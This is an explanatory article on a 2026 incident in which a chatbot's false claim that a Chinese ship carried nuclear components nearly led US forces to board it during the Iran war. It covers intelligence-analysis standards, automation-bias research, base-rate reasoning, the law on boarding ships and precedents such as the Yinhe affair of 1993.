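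The directives were written for human writers, and a chatbot can imitate compliance with them. Told to follow Directive 203, it can add a probability, a confidence level and a paragraph on alternatives without anyone having thought about the ship. Writing out the other explanations may change a person's mind, but if a machine writes them, they may only make the report look more careful. Citations are harder to fake, because a reader can open the cited document and see whether it supports the statement.

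### Did the standards apply to SOCPAC?

Directive 203 covers the "intelligence community", which US law defines as a list of organisations that includes the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed services. The list does not include SOCPAC or regional military commands such as CENTCOM, so the directive probably did not bind SOCPAC directly.

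The directive may still have bound the analyst. The Defense Intelligence Agency employs many of the civilian analysts at military commands, and the directive applies to their agency wherever they work. Military manuals on intelligence analysis draw on the same standards, so a uniformed analyst would probably have learned them too. Either way, the analyst had most likely heard of the rule about separating information from judgement.

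The standards are also flexible, since analysts are to apply them in a way that suits a report's purpose and the time available, and timeliness is itself one of the requirements. With a ship approaching port, an analyst could reasonably have written a short report, but could still have stated in it that the contents of the crates were unconfirmed. TechSpot reports that analysts were under growing pressure to put out reports faster with AI, which would have made the most time-consuming standards the easiest to skip.

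### The rule on labelling AI-assisted intelligence

The clearest labelling rule is in ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the Biden administration issued three days before leaving office. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the intelligence data they receive, for example with a watermark. They may omit the notice if operational needs, security or source protection prevent it. The Trump administration amended the directive to match its orders on diversity programs, but kept the labelling rule. ODNI now keeps the text on its archive site, and it is uncertain whether the directive was still in force in spring 2026.

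The directive also applies to the intelligence community, so its scope raises the same difficulty as before. It would cover a chatbot that an intelligence agency ran on a classified network, but might not cover one that SOCPAC had acquired for itself. It exempts free public chatbots that an agency has not modified, but only if their use follows other laws and policies. An analyst who typed classified intercepts into such a chatbot would have broken those policies and lost the exemption.

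The report on the ship probably had no AI label, or none that its readers noticed. According to the CNN extract on Slashdot, officials learned only just before the operation that AI had helped generate it.

An AI label would have given commanders a reason to call the analyst, but it might not have changed their minds. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested labels on almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Readers found headlines with an AI label less credible, even when they were true, but the effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. If most intelligence reports carry an AI label, as they may before long, officers will probably stop paying attention to it.

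Directive 505 requires less verification. It makes staff responsible for analysis they base on AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the software's output. It also calls for a traceable link between input data and output, as far as practicable. But it does not require a second person to check an AI-assisted statement against its source before the report goes out. No published rule is known to have required SOCPAC to do this, and CNN found no single verification standard across the military.

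### Where a reviewer could have caught the error

The analyst had the best chance to catch the error, with access to the intelligence on the manifest. Comparing it with the chatbot's statement about the cargo might have taken a few minutes. If the intelligence did not mention nuclear components, the next step was to ask where the claim about them had come from. The Maritime Executive writes that the analyst did not detect the error, but that doesn't show whether the analyst checked for one.

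A colleague or supervisor, even one who knew nothing about centrifuges, could have caught the error before release by asking for the document behind the report's most important sentence. The reviewer could have checked whether an intercept named this ship and this voyage, but if the analyst had only the chatbot's answer to show, the reviewer would have known that the claim had no source yet. The accounts don't mention any review at this stage, and if there was one, the reviewer missed the problem.

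The report became harder to check once it left the command. Readers elsewhere had the conclusion but perhaps not the intercepts, which often circulate only among people with special clearance. They could still have asked SOCPAC for the evidence, compared the cargo with their own shipping records, or consulted specialists. The Department of Energy and its laboratories employ people who know what a centrifuge plant buys, and who had been right about the aluminium tubes. A specialist would have looked for a part number, a maker or a technical specification, and a report with none of these would immediately have looked weak.

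Wide circulation can make checking less likely, because each office may assume that another has already done it. It can also create false confirmation. If one headquarters repeats the claim in its daily summary and another cites that summary, a commander may see three documents that all go back to one chatbot answer. Analysts have long called this problem circular reporting, and they usually guard against it with citations that lead back to the original evidence. CNN did not report that it happened with the ship.

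Asking for the source would have shown that the evidence did not establish the claim, which was reason enough to wait. It would not have exposed a falsified manifest or settled what a dual-use part was for.

### Why people accept wrong answers from machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first studied it among pilots and other operators of automated equipment, long before chatbots. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested it in a military setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. Some then received a suggestion from an AI system, others from a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

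In the study, people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to following it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. An analyst who has recently begun using a chatbot at work may be in the middle group. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures. The study is also now mainly of historical interest, because its AI only made a suggestion, while a chatbot gives reasons and answers objections.

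Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each had 20 hours of instruction in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors the advice was sound throughout, and for the others the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. The doctors were working in their own field and had learned that such systems make mistakes. The sample was small, and the advice was wrong more often than a good model's would be, but the situation is close to the analyst's.

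*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a larger experiment on time pressure and motivation. The 1,372 participants were given short reasoning problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. Compared with people working alone, chatbot users answered correctly 25 percentage points more often when the chatbot was right and 15 points less often when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Payment for correct answers and immediate feedback improved performance, but wrong answers from the chatbot still made people less accurate. People could solve these puzzles by thinking harder, but the analyst could not have worked out what was in the hold without checking the records.

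People's trust in an answer depends partly on how it looks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence but were no more accurate. This is the closest experimental parallel to the effect that the second use of AI may have had on the ship report.

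In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model included sources. This supports Directive 206's approach, provided that people open the sources.

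These experiments help explain the analyst's mistake, but they explain much less about the officers who received the report. If the report had no AI label, those officers did not know they were relying on a machine. They were trusting a colleague at another command and a review they assumed had taken place. Teaching officers to be sceptical of AI would not have helped them much with a document that showed no sign of AI use.

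### How little one alarm can mean

Reviewers also need to ask how common the reported activity is, which is called its base rate. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that one voyage in 100,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapons program, and that a check flags 99% of those voyages and only 0.1% of innocent ones. A flagged voyage has only about a 1% chance of carrying the parts, though most people would guess that it almost certainly does.

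Of 10 million voyages, 100 carry the parts and 9,999,900 don't. The check flags 99 of the voyages that carry the parts. It also flags 0.1% of those that don't, which is about 10,000.

| Invented figures | Ships with the parts | Innocent ships | Chance that a ship in this group has the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voyages | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by one check | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
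| Flagged by one check, then reworded | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Flagged by two independent checks | 98 | about 10 | about 91% |

If a second check is as good as the first and independent of it, meaning that their mistakes are unrelated, it clears all but about 10 of the 10,000 innocent ships and keeps 98 of the 99 guilty ones. Rewording the first answer clears none of the innocent ships, because it only improves how the false alarms are written. The second use of AI on the ship's report belongs in the table's rewording row.

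The same calculation is shorter with odds. The check is 990 times as likely to flag a guilty ship as an innocent one (0.99 ÷ 0.001), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 990:

1 to 99,999 → about 1 to 101 → about 9.8 to 1

Somebody presumably had a reason to look at the real ship, and good grounds for suspicion would have raised the starting probability. If one in 100 ships with a similar history carried such parts, a single flag from the same check would raise the probability to 91%. But the suspicion has to come from separate evidence. If an intercept made the analyst suspicious and the chatbot then relied on the same intercept, counting both the suspicion and the chatbot's answer would count the intercept twice.

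A chatbot reading a vague manifest would also probably be far less accurate than this hypothetical check. If it wrongly flagged 10% of innocent ships rather than 0.1%, a flag would mean only a 9% chance that the claim was true, even with the higher starting figure of one in 100.

An independent second check is hard to get. If it reads the same documents and repeats half of the first check's false alarms, about 5,000 innocent ships remain with the 98 guilty ones, and the chance that a flagged ship is guilty is still only about 2%. Asking another company's chatbot may not solve this. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The most accurate models made especially similar mistakes.

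In Feng's article, Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommends the traditional practice of checking information against multiple sources. For the ship, that would have meant finding evidence the chatbot had not already used, such as the loading port's copy of the cargo list, the maker's record of the sale, or an account from someone who had seen inside the crates.

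## The planned boarding and how it was stopped

No published account mentions anyone looking for such evidence before US forces prepared to stop the ship. Lillis and Cohen write that the military "swung into action" with plans to intercept it. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and planes were in the air, according to two sources in each case, when officials examined the report more closely and found the error. CNN's account gives no times, so the alarm and the halt could have been a few hours or several days apart.

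### How close the boarding came

"Preparing to board" could mean that Marines were checking their weapons 200 miles from the ship or sitting in a helicopter with the engines running. The role of the aircraft is also unclear. In the passage Raw Story quotes, CNN wrote of "planes", a word people in the military rarely use for helicopters. If the sources chose that word, the aircraft were probably watching the ship or standing by to protect the boarding party, rather than carrying the Marines.

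Aircraft in the air show that the plan to intercept the ship was serious, but not that the boarding was minutes away. Commanders often launch aircraft early because the flight takes time, and recalling them uses little more than fuel. In June 2019, for example, President Trump called off air strikes on Iran, by his own account ten minutes before they were due.

Which officials stopped the boarding, why they looked into the report and how much time they had left are not public. The Maritime Executive returned to the story three days after CNN published it but added nothing on these points. It reported that the boarding was halted before any action on the water and that the ship continued its commercial voyage, though the site may have inferred the second detail from the cancellation.

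The officials discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, but it is unclear which they learned first. If they learned about the AI first, the claim about the cargo may have looked sound to them until then. If they first noticed that no document supported the claim, they would probably also have stopped a report written entirely by a person.

It is also unclear how they established that the claim was wrong. They may have read the intelligence on the manifest, phoned the analyst or had separate information about the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false", which suggests that they disproved the claim rather than only failing to find a source for it.

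### How US forces board a ship at sea

The US Navy's boarding procedure, called "visit, board, search and seizure", begins with tracking. Most merchant ships broadcast their identity, position and speed. If one stops broadcasting, patrol aircraft, drones, satellites and warships' radar can still follow it. A crew can broadcast a false name, so someone should also confirm the ship's identity by sight.

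A warship then closes in and hails the ship, calling its bridge by radio. The warship's officers ask for the ship's name, flag, cargo, last port and destination, and compare the answers with what they already know. If they still want a search, they tell the captain to slow down or stop and to gather the crew in one place. Most captains comply, because their crews are unarmed and a cargo ship cannot outrun a destroyer.

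The boarding team arrives in small boats and climbs a ladder, or slides down ropes from a helicopter. A separate helicopter, often carrying a marksman, watches the deck, while aircraft further out look for approaching boats, planes or missiles. The team takes control of the bridge and engine room, then checks the ship's papers and cargo. Sailors with some extra training can board a cooperative ship. If the captain refuses to stop or the crew may resist, commanders usually send Marines or special operations forces.

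If a ship does not stop, a warship normally escalates from repeated warnings to shots across the bow, and then to fire aimed at the engines or steering.

Forces can take control of a ship quickly, but searching it may take days. A large container ship carries thousands of containers, many of them stacked under others. If the Chinese ship was carrying dual-use goods, even opening the right crate might not have shown that the report was wrong, and the search could have continued while the Chinese government protested.

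### Who approves a boarding

The president and the defense secretary set the rules for using force, and regional commanders such as Admiral Cooper at CENTCOM apply them. The rules usually let commanders in the region decide on routine boardings, such as those of small boats suspected of smuggling. Before US forces board a foreign merchant ship suspected of carrying weapons, officials in Washington from the departments of Defense, State, Justice and Homeland Security, among others, normally agree on what to do under the Maritime Operational Threat Response plan, and diplomats usually ask the flag state for permission.

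In wartime, however, a president who orders a blockade authorises commanders in advance to stop ships that break it, so they need not ask about each one. Even so, Cooper would very probably have consulted Hegseth or Trump before putting armed Americans on a Chinese ship.

CNN did not report whether anyone had approved the boarding. Its sources' account is equally consistent with an operation still awaiting approval and with an approved one that somebody stopped at the last moment. Staffs routinely plan an operation, move people into position and launch surveillance aircraft before a decision is made, so that forces are ready if it is approved. If approval was still pending, the officials who "dug deeper" may have been the ones preparing the case for it.

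### How a report from Hawaii could start it

The analyst could not order forces to the ship, so an officer with authority over forces in the Middle East must have read or heard about the report and decided to plan an interception. Commands share intelligence reports over classified networks with anyone who has the clearance and a reason to read them, so a report from Hawaii could reach CENTCOM's staff within minutes.

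A ship sailing from China to the Gulf spends most of its voyage in the area of US Indo-Pacific Command, the regional command to which SOCPAC belongs, and enters CENTCOM's area only in the Arabian Sea. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of Indo-Pacific Command, shared command of the blockade of Iran, which began in April and extended into his region. Staff under him therefore had good reason to follow ships on that route and pass what they knew to CENTCOM.

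Nuclear components are also a plausible subject for a special operations analyst. In 2017 US Special Operations Command became responsible for coordinating the military's efforts against weapons of mass destruction, and special operations forces train to board ships that may be carrying them. A report on nuclear components from that community would have looked like the work of experts.

### US interdictions around Iran that spring

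The campaign to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed, began on 19 March, when US aircraft started attacking Iranian naval vessels and drones. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad, Pakistan, then failed. The United States imposed a naval blockade at 10:00 Washington time on 13 April. It applied only to ships going to or from Iran and lasted until 18 June. A second blockade began on 14 July, too late to be relevant to the planned boarding.

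| Period in 2026 | State of the war | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Late February to 7 April | Open fighting | None |
| 8 to 12 April | Ceasefire | None |
| 13 April to 18 June | Ceasefire | Ships going to or from Iran |

Navies enforce blockades mostly by radioing ships to turn back. According to Task & Purpose, a US military news site, American forces took no direct action against a ship until 19 April, six days after the blockade began.

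The Maritime Executive places the incident at "the height of the Iran conflict", which suggests the weeks before the ceasefire, but the phrase is too loose to be sure. The incident could also have happened during the blockade, which covered more than half of the spring, gave analysts a reason to study cargoes and kept boarding teams nearby.

If the incident happened during the blockade, however, US forces could have stopped a ship bound for Iran without a claim that it carried nuclear components. The importance of the cargo therefore suggests either that the blockade had not yet begun or that the ship was not obviously heading for an Iranian port. The report that the ship sailed on after the halt, if true, suggests the same. A ship going to the United Arab Emirates or Oman, for example, would have been outside the blockade, but an analyst might have suspected that someone planned to forward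 the goods to Iran.

### The "gift from China"

The first ship US forces seized under the blockade was the Touska, a 295-metre Iranian-flagged container ship. Ship-tracking data showed that it had come from Port Klang in Malaysia, according to *CENTCOM Releases Footage of Marines Seizing Iranian Cargo Ship Touska* (2026), a post on the blog of the military equipment seller Chase Tactical. On 19 April it was crossing the northern Arabian Sea at 17 knots, bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas.

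According to CENTCOM's statement, reproduced in Naval News' *U.S. Navy Destroyer Disables Iranian-Flagged Cargo Vessel* (2026), the destroyer USS Spruance repeatedly warned the cargo ship's crew over six hours that they were violating the blockade. When the ship kept going, the Spruance ordered the crew to leave the engine room, then fired several rounds into it from a 5-inch gun, disabling the ship's propulsion. Marines flew in by helicopter from the amphibious assault ship USS Tripoli and roped down onto the deck, according to Army Recognition's (2026) description of CENTCOM's video.

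Trump announced the seizure on social media. He boasted that the Navy had stopped the ship by "blowing a hole in the engineroom" (NPR story in Michigan Public, 2026) and said it was under US Treasury sanctions for earlier illegal activity. Marines were in control of the ship, and US forces were still searching its containers the next day.

Soon afterwards Trump said the ship had carried some things that weren't "very nice — a gift from China, perhaps, I don't know", according to SAN's *Trump says ship seized by US had 'gift from China' for Iran*. He said he had thought he had an understanding with Xi, but that this was how war went. He did not explain what the gift was. The headline leaves out "perhaps, I don't know", which makes the remark sound more definite.

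According to SAN's summary, the Washington Post reported that the Touska was carrying dual-use chemicals that officials said were for missiles. SAN does not name the chemicals. One example of a dual-use chemical is ammonium perchlorate, which is the main ingredient of most solid rocket fuel but is also used in fireworks. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that China rejected "any false association and speculation". China had earlier assured the United States that it would not send weapons to Iran.

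The public evidence for a Chinese "gift" is therefore thin. The voyage from Malaysia does not settle whether the chemicals came from China, because a container can change ships in a large port such as Port Klang. Even if they did come from China, that would not show that the Chinese government sent them or knew of them. Trump's remark shows what he was prepared to believe, which may have mattered more than the evidence to officers reading a report about another ship.

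The seizure also shows how quickly a boarding can become violent even if the other ship never fires, because its captain only has to refuse to stop. The Spruance gave the crew time to leave the engine room, but someone could still have been killed if a shell had gone astray or a sailor had stayed behind. A Chinese captain might have stopped when told to or kept going while asking Beijing for instructions, and nobody can tell which from the plan CNN described.

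### Why the claim could have seemed plausible

Other intelligence that spring pointed to Chinese help for Iran. In April, shortly after the ceasefire, CNN reported that Beijing was preparing to send shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, according to US intelligence. Two of CNN's sources said there were signs that China would send them through third countries to hide their origin. CBS News, citing two officials, then reported intelligence that Beijing had considered sending air defense systems, possibly also through third countries. The two stories may rest on the same intelligence.

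An officer who had seen that intelligence would not have been surprised by a report of a Chinese ship with a hidden cargo. An innocent destination would have given the officer little reassurance, because the intelligence described shipments through third countries. If the report on the ship came earlier, in March, neither the Touska nor these news stories can explain the reaction to it, though officials may already have known some of the underlying intelligence.

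The Chinese embassy in Washington denied transferring military equipment, The Jerusalem Post reported. The newspaper also cited American officials who had told NBC that China's wartime assistance was not significant and had no decisive effect on the fighting. Analysts in the same article described a flow of dual-use technology and components that supported both Iran's civilian infrastructure and its military industry.

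None of these reports concerned nuclear weapons. Shoulder-fired missiles would help Iran shoot down aircraft, and missile chemicals would help it rebuild an arsenal it already had, but supplying parts for a bomb would be a much graver step for China. Evidence that Beijing would take the smaller risks justified more suspicion of Chinese cargoes in general but did little to support this particular claim, although an alarmed reader could easily have thought it did.

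### A working check or a lucky one

On a favourable reading, the halt shows that human review worked. Officials asked where a serious claim had come from, found that it was wrong and stopped the operation before anyone reached the ship. A military can prepare quickly and still check before it commits itself. On this reading, the aircraft were a sensible precaution, and the error led only to some wasted fuel and lost sleep.

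On an unfavourable reading, the review came late and only by chance. The report had led to an operational plan before anyone caught the error. The boarding might have gone ahead if the officials had been busier or less uneasy.

The late discovery of the error is fairly well established, because CNN reported that officials looked more closely at the intelligence "only just before the planned operation". The idea that they found it by luck is a guess. A final examination of the intelligence would be normal before an operation this serious, and a proposal to board a Chinese ship would have drawn scrutiny from senior officers and lawyers. Officials may have found the error because of these checks.

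That would be less reassuring than it sounds, because most targets attract less attention. If a chatbot had wrongly identified a warehouse in Iran as a weapons store, fewer senior people would have seen the report, and an air strike might have left nothing to check. The school strike in the same war, covered by The Decoder, is a warning of this because others missed an analyst's note.

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of AI systems, argued more broadly on the news programme Democracy Now! that the human who is supposed to correct an AI system's mistakes often just approves its decisions under the time pressure of war. The ship incident is a partial counterexample, because somebody refused to approve. Earlier readers let the claim through, but probably without knowing that AI was involved.

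Officials may also have had more time than it seems. At 15 knots, a ship 500 nautical miles from port needs about 33 hours to reach it. US forces could have followed such a ship for most of that time while someone checked the manifest. They would have had much less time if the ship was in the Gulf, close to its destination. The ship's position when the planes took off would show whether officials had to decide quickly or went ahead with a plan before they had enough evidence.

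A few other facts would help decide between the two readings.

| Fact | Would suggest that review worked | Would suggest luck |
|---|---|---|
| Who examined the report | Officers assigned to check intelligence before operations | Someone who happened to see it |
| What prompted them | A required step in approving the boarding | A chance remark or a private doubt |
| What remained before the boarding | Further checks or a final approval | Nothing but the order to go |
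| What happened to similar errors | Reviewers usually caught them | Some reached completed operations |

The military's own records could probably fill in the first three rows, since headquarters log orders, approvals and aircraft launch times. The fourth row would be harder to fill in. The Maritime Executive, relaying CNN's sources, reports that comparable errors had happened before, but does not give their number or outcomes. A false report that nobody questioned would still be on file as true, and to find it, someone would have to check a sample of past AI-assisted reports against the original evidence.

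## What boarding a Chinese ship could have led to

If nobody had rechecked the evidence, armed Americans would probably have boarded a Chinese ship and searched it for nuclear components that were not there. One of CNN's sources thought the report "almost started a war". The quote does not name the countries, but the natural reading, which The Jerusalem Post shares, is that they were the United States and China. How close the two came to war depends on how Beijing would have responded, which depends partly on whether the boarding would have been legal.

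### Boarding a foreign ship in peacetime

Under Article 92 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the country whose flag a ship flies has jurisdiction over it on the high seas, unless the convention or another treaty makes an exception. The rule also covers most waters within 200 nautical miles of a coast, so it applies in the Gulf of Oman and the middle of the Persian Gulf. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts this rule as customary international law.

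One exception is the "right of visit" in Article 110, as explained in *Law of the sea*, a guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship if there are reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting. It may also board a ship that seems to have no nationality, or to be hiding that it has the same nationality as the warship. The boarding officers first check the ship's papers, and may search further only if they are still suspicious. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner is entitled to compensation.

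Carrying nuclear components is not one of the grounds in the law of the sea for boarding a foreign ship. In December 2002, Spanish marines boarded the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea at Washington's request and found 15 Scud missiles under bags of cement. They could board because the ship flew no flag, but nobody had a legal right to keep the missiles, which Yemen had bought, so the United States let the ship go. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, noted that the Pentagon also called the tanker Tifani "stateless" when it announced in April 2026 that US forces had boarded it. US forces could not have used that justification to board a properly registered Chinese ship.

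The remaining option is to ask the flag state for consent. The United States has standing agreements with Panama, Liberia and several other popular flag states for searching ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related goods. Under the agreement with Liberia, the United States can assume consent if it gets no reply within two hours. China has no such agreement with the United States. Western governments hold that older UN sanctions on Iran came back into force in September 2025. China was still disputing this in June 2026, according to *Enabling Iran* (2026), a timeline by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Even if the sanctions are in force, they require the flag state's consent for a search on the high seas.

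### What the war changed

The United States was at war with Iran, and a country at war may use its warships to stop neutral merchant ships outside neutral waters and search them for contraband, without the flag state's permission. Contraband means goods bound for the enemy that could be useful in the fighting. On 16 April the US Navy claimed this right over any ship suspected of carrying contraband, wherever it was, in a notice circulated by JMIC (2026), an information centre for merchant shipping. The test in the notice is where the goods are going, so a Chinese ship bound for Dubai could qualify if somebody meant to send its crates on to Iran.

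Weapons are "absolute" contraband. USNI News' *U.S. Expands Search for Contraband as Iranian Blockade Continues* (2026) lists nuclear material, metals and machinery as "conditional" contraband, and Lloyd's List adds machine tools and dual-use electronics. Forces may capture conditional contraband when the circumstances suggest a military use. A false claim by the chatbot that ordinary industrial goods were for a nuclear weapons program would therefore have supplied the evidence of military use needed to capture them.

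The date of the planned boarding also matters because the *San Remo Manual* of 1994, an influential but non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare, requires a country to publish a list of contraband before capturing any on neutral ships. If the boarding was planned for March, China could have argued that US forces could inspect the cargo but not seize it.

A blockade is simpler, because the cargo hardly matters. CENTCOM's *U.S. to Blockade Ships Entering or Exiting Iranian Ports* (2026) announced that the blockade of Iran would apply to ships of all nations, so Chinese-flagged ships were not exempt. Crews later received warnings, also circulated by JMIC, that failure to comply immediately could lead to "disabling or destructive fire".

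| Rule | Ship under the Chinese flag | Chinese-owned ship under Panama's flag |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime right of visit | No ground for boarding, so the US needs Beijing's consent | No ground for boarding, but a standing agreement makes Panama's consent quick to get |
| Wartime search for contraband | Legal on reasonable suspicion that the goods are going to Iran | The same |
| Blockade | Legal if the ship is using an Iranian port | The same |
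| Who can complain as flag state | China | Panama, though China could still protest on behalf of the owner and any Chinese crew |

Ships on Hong Kong's register belong in the Chinese column.

China could have argued that the wartime rules didn't apply. Its ambassador to the UN called the attacks on Iran illegal, but the law of naval warfare applies to both sides regardless of who started the war. A better objection would have been that a ceasefire had begun. In 1951 the UN Security Council rejected Egypt's claim that it could still search ships bound for Israel more than two years after the two countries' armistice. But the 2026 ceasefire was only a few weeks old and talks were failing, so China's argument would have been much weaker.

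The United States has accepted such a search of one of its own ships. In January 1986, during the Iran-Iraq War, Iranian sailors boarded the American freighter President Taylor near the Gulf, checked its cargo and let it go. The US government acknowledged that a country at war has some right to conduct such searches.

A wartime boarding based on honest suspicion would therefore probably have been legal under either flag. But the US would have found it awkward to claim "reasonable grounds" once it emerged that a chatbot had supplied them. Beijing's anger also would not have depended only on whether the boarding was legal.

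### The Yinhe, 1993

In a very similar case in the summer of 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for poison gas to Iran. Associated Press' *China Rebukes U.S. Error* (1993) described the alleged cargo as at least 24 containers of thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, which can be used to make mustard gas and nerve agents.

John Tkacik, who led China analysis in the State Department's intelligence bureau, recalled in an oral history that appears in van Heijst's *Spy vs Spy* (2018) that he and his colleagues thought the intelligence was "solid gold". It went to the White House in the president's daily brief, and word spread that Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, was planning to stop the ship at sea. Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the manifest, which confirmed that it existed but not what was inside.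 The containers stood so close together that nobody could open its doors.

American diplomats first tried quietly to persuade China to call the ship home. In early August Beijing made the dispute public, denied the charge and accused the United States of bullying. It said the cargo for Iran was paper products, metals and machine parts. By then the ship was in the Gulf, and US warships followed it from 3 August. According to The Independent's *US cargo threat*, Secretary of State Warren Christopher said, "We have reliable information that there are chemical weapons on board that ship." His claim went further than the intelligence, which was about raw materials.

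The United States wanted its navy to search the ship, and China refused. The Independent reported that President Jiang Zemin had told visiting American congressmen the ship carried no banned chemicals, and that China had offered an inspection in Dubai. By 24 August, the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993) described a compromise in which Saudi officials would direct the inspection in Dammam port.

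The search began on 28 August, with Chinese and American officials present, and covered more than 600 containers. The CIA's team went straight to the container it suspected and, as Tkacik remembered it, found "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff". On 4 September the State Department admitted there was no trace of the two chemicals on board.

The State Department did not apologise. Its spokesman, Mike McCurry, called the inconvenience "unfortunate" and said the information had come from several credible sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. Some officials privately insisted that the chemicals had been on the ship at the start and that the crew had unloaded them or thrown them overboard. The South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light* challenged this account by pointing out that American forces had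 been watching the ship.

China demanded a public apology and $13 million, and Washington refused both. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reports that Chinese officials used the same language about the Yinhe as about the American charge that China had sold missile parts to Pakistan, for which the United States had just imposed sanctions. They implied that if American intelligence was wrong about the ship, it could also be wrong about the missiles.

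The resentment lasted. Tkacik said that from then on, China brought up the Yinhe whenever Americans presented intelligence about weapons sales. Many Chinese accounts also say that the United States cut off the ship's satellite navigation, and give this as a reason China built its own system, BeiDou. The evidence for the cut-off is thin, and Chinese engineers had already proposed a national system in the 1980s, but the story's popularity suggests that people in China still remember the affair.

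The Yinhe was innocent, but the general suspicion behind the search was sound, because Chinese suppliers did send goods for chemical weapons to Iran. In 1997 the United States imposed sanctions on seven Chinese people and companies and one Hong Kong company for knowingly helping Iran's chemical weapons program, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Sanctions Against Chinese & Hong Kong Individuals and Firms* (1997) records.

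Inspectors needed a port, cranes and about a week to establish that the Yinhe was not carrying the chemicals. A boarding team at sea could not have searched a ship that thoroughly. If it found nothing suspicious in the containers it could reach, it would have had to release the ship or take it somewhere it could be searched fully. Beijing would have found it much harder to overlook a week's detention than a visit of a few hours.

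### Belgrade and Hainan

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five bombs. *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that three journalists were killed and 21 embassy staff wounded. The United States said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away and that the CIA had marked the wrong building, partly because of old maps. An intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target beforehand, but the strike went ahead.

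Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China. The Chinese government called off high-level military exchanges, postponed arms control talks and suspended its human rights dialogue with Washington. It demanded an apology, an investigation, a published report and punishment for those responsible. President Clinton apologised repeatedly, including in a telephone call to Jiang on 14 May. The United States agreed in July to pay $4.5 million for the dead and wounded, and in December to pay $28 million for the building.

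China never accepted the American explanation that an outdated map was to blame. When an American envoy presented it in June, Chinese officials replied that it was far from convincing. China would have been at least as reluctant to believe that a chatbot had made an error, especially while the Americans kept the log secret.

The other crisis began on 1 April 2001, when a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. It released them after the American ambassador signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. The plane returned to the United States in pieces that summer. China asked for $1 million to cover its costs and rejected an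 American offer of about $34,000.

In both cases people died or were detained, the public was furious, and each government suspected the other of acting on purpose. Neither government responded with force. They protested, suspended talks, expressed regret in careful wording and argued about money.

Those precedents are old, however. China was then trying to join the World Trade Organization and could do little against American forces far from its coast. By 2026 it had more choices than in 1999, including some dangerous ones. It had the world's largest navy by number of ships and a base in Djibouti, and it had kept warships on patrol near the Gulf of Aden since 2008. DW (2026) raised the possibility that China might use the base to escort ships past the American blockade.

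### Who could have called whom

The two presidents have had a hotline since 1998, and the defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. Officers from both sides also meet under a 1998 agreement on safety at sea. But these channels help only if both sides use them. In the first hours after the Hainan collision, the American ambassador struggled to reach any senior Chinese official. In 2022 China cancelled several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

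Military contacts between the two countries had recovered by the time of the war. On 31 October 2025 Hegseth met China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia, and a day or two later he said they had agreed to set up more military channels. Naval officers from both countries held safety talks in Hawaii that November. But in January 2026 China put two of its most senior generals under investigation, including Liu Zhenli, the nearest counterpart to General Caine. That spring, an American commander might well have been able to call the Chinese military but not known whom to ask for.

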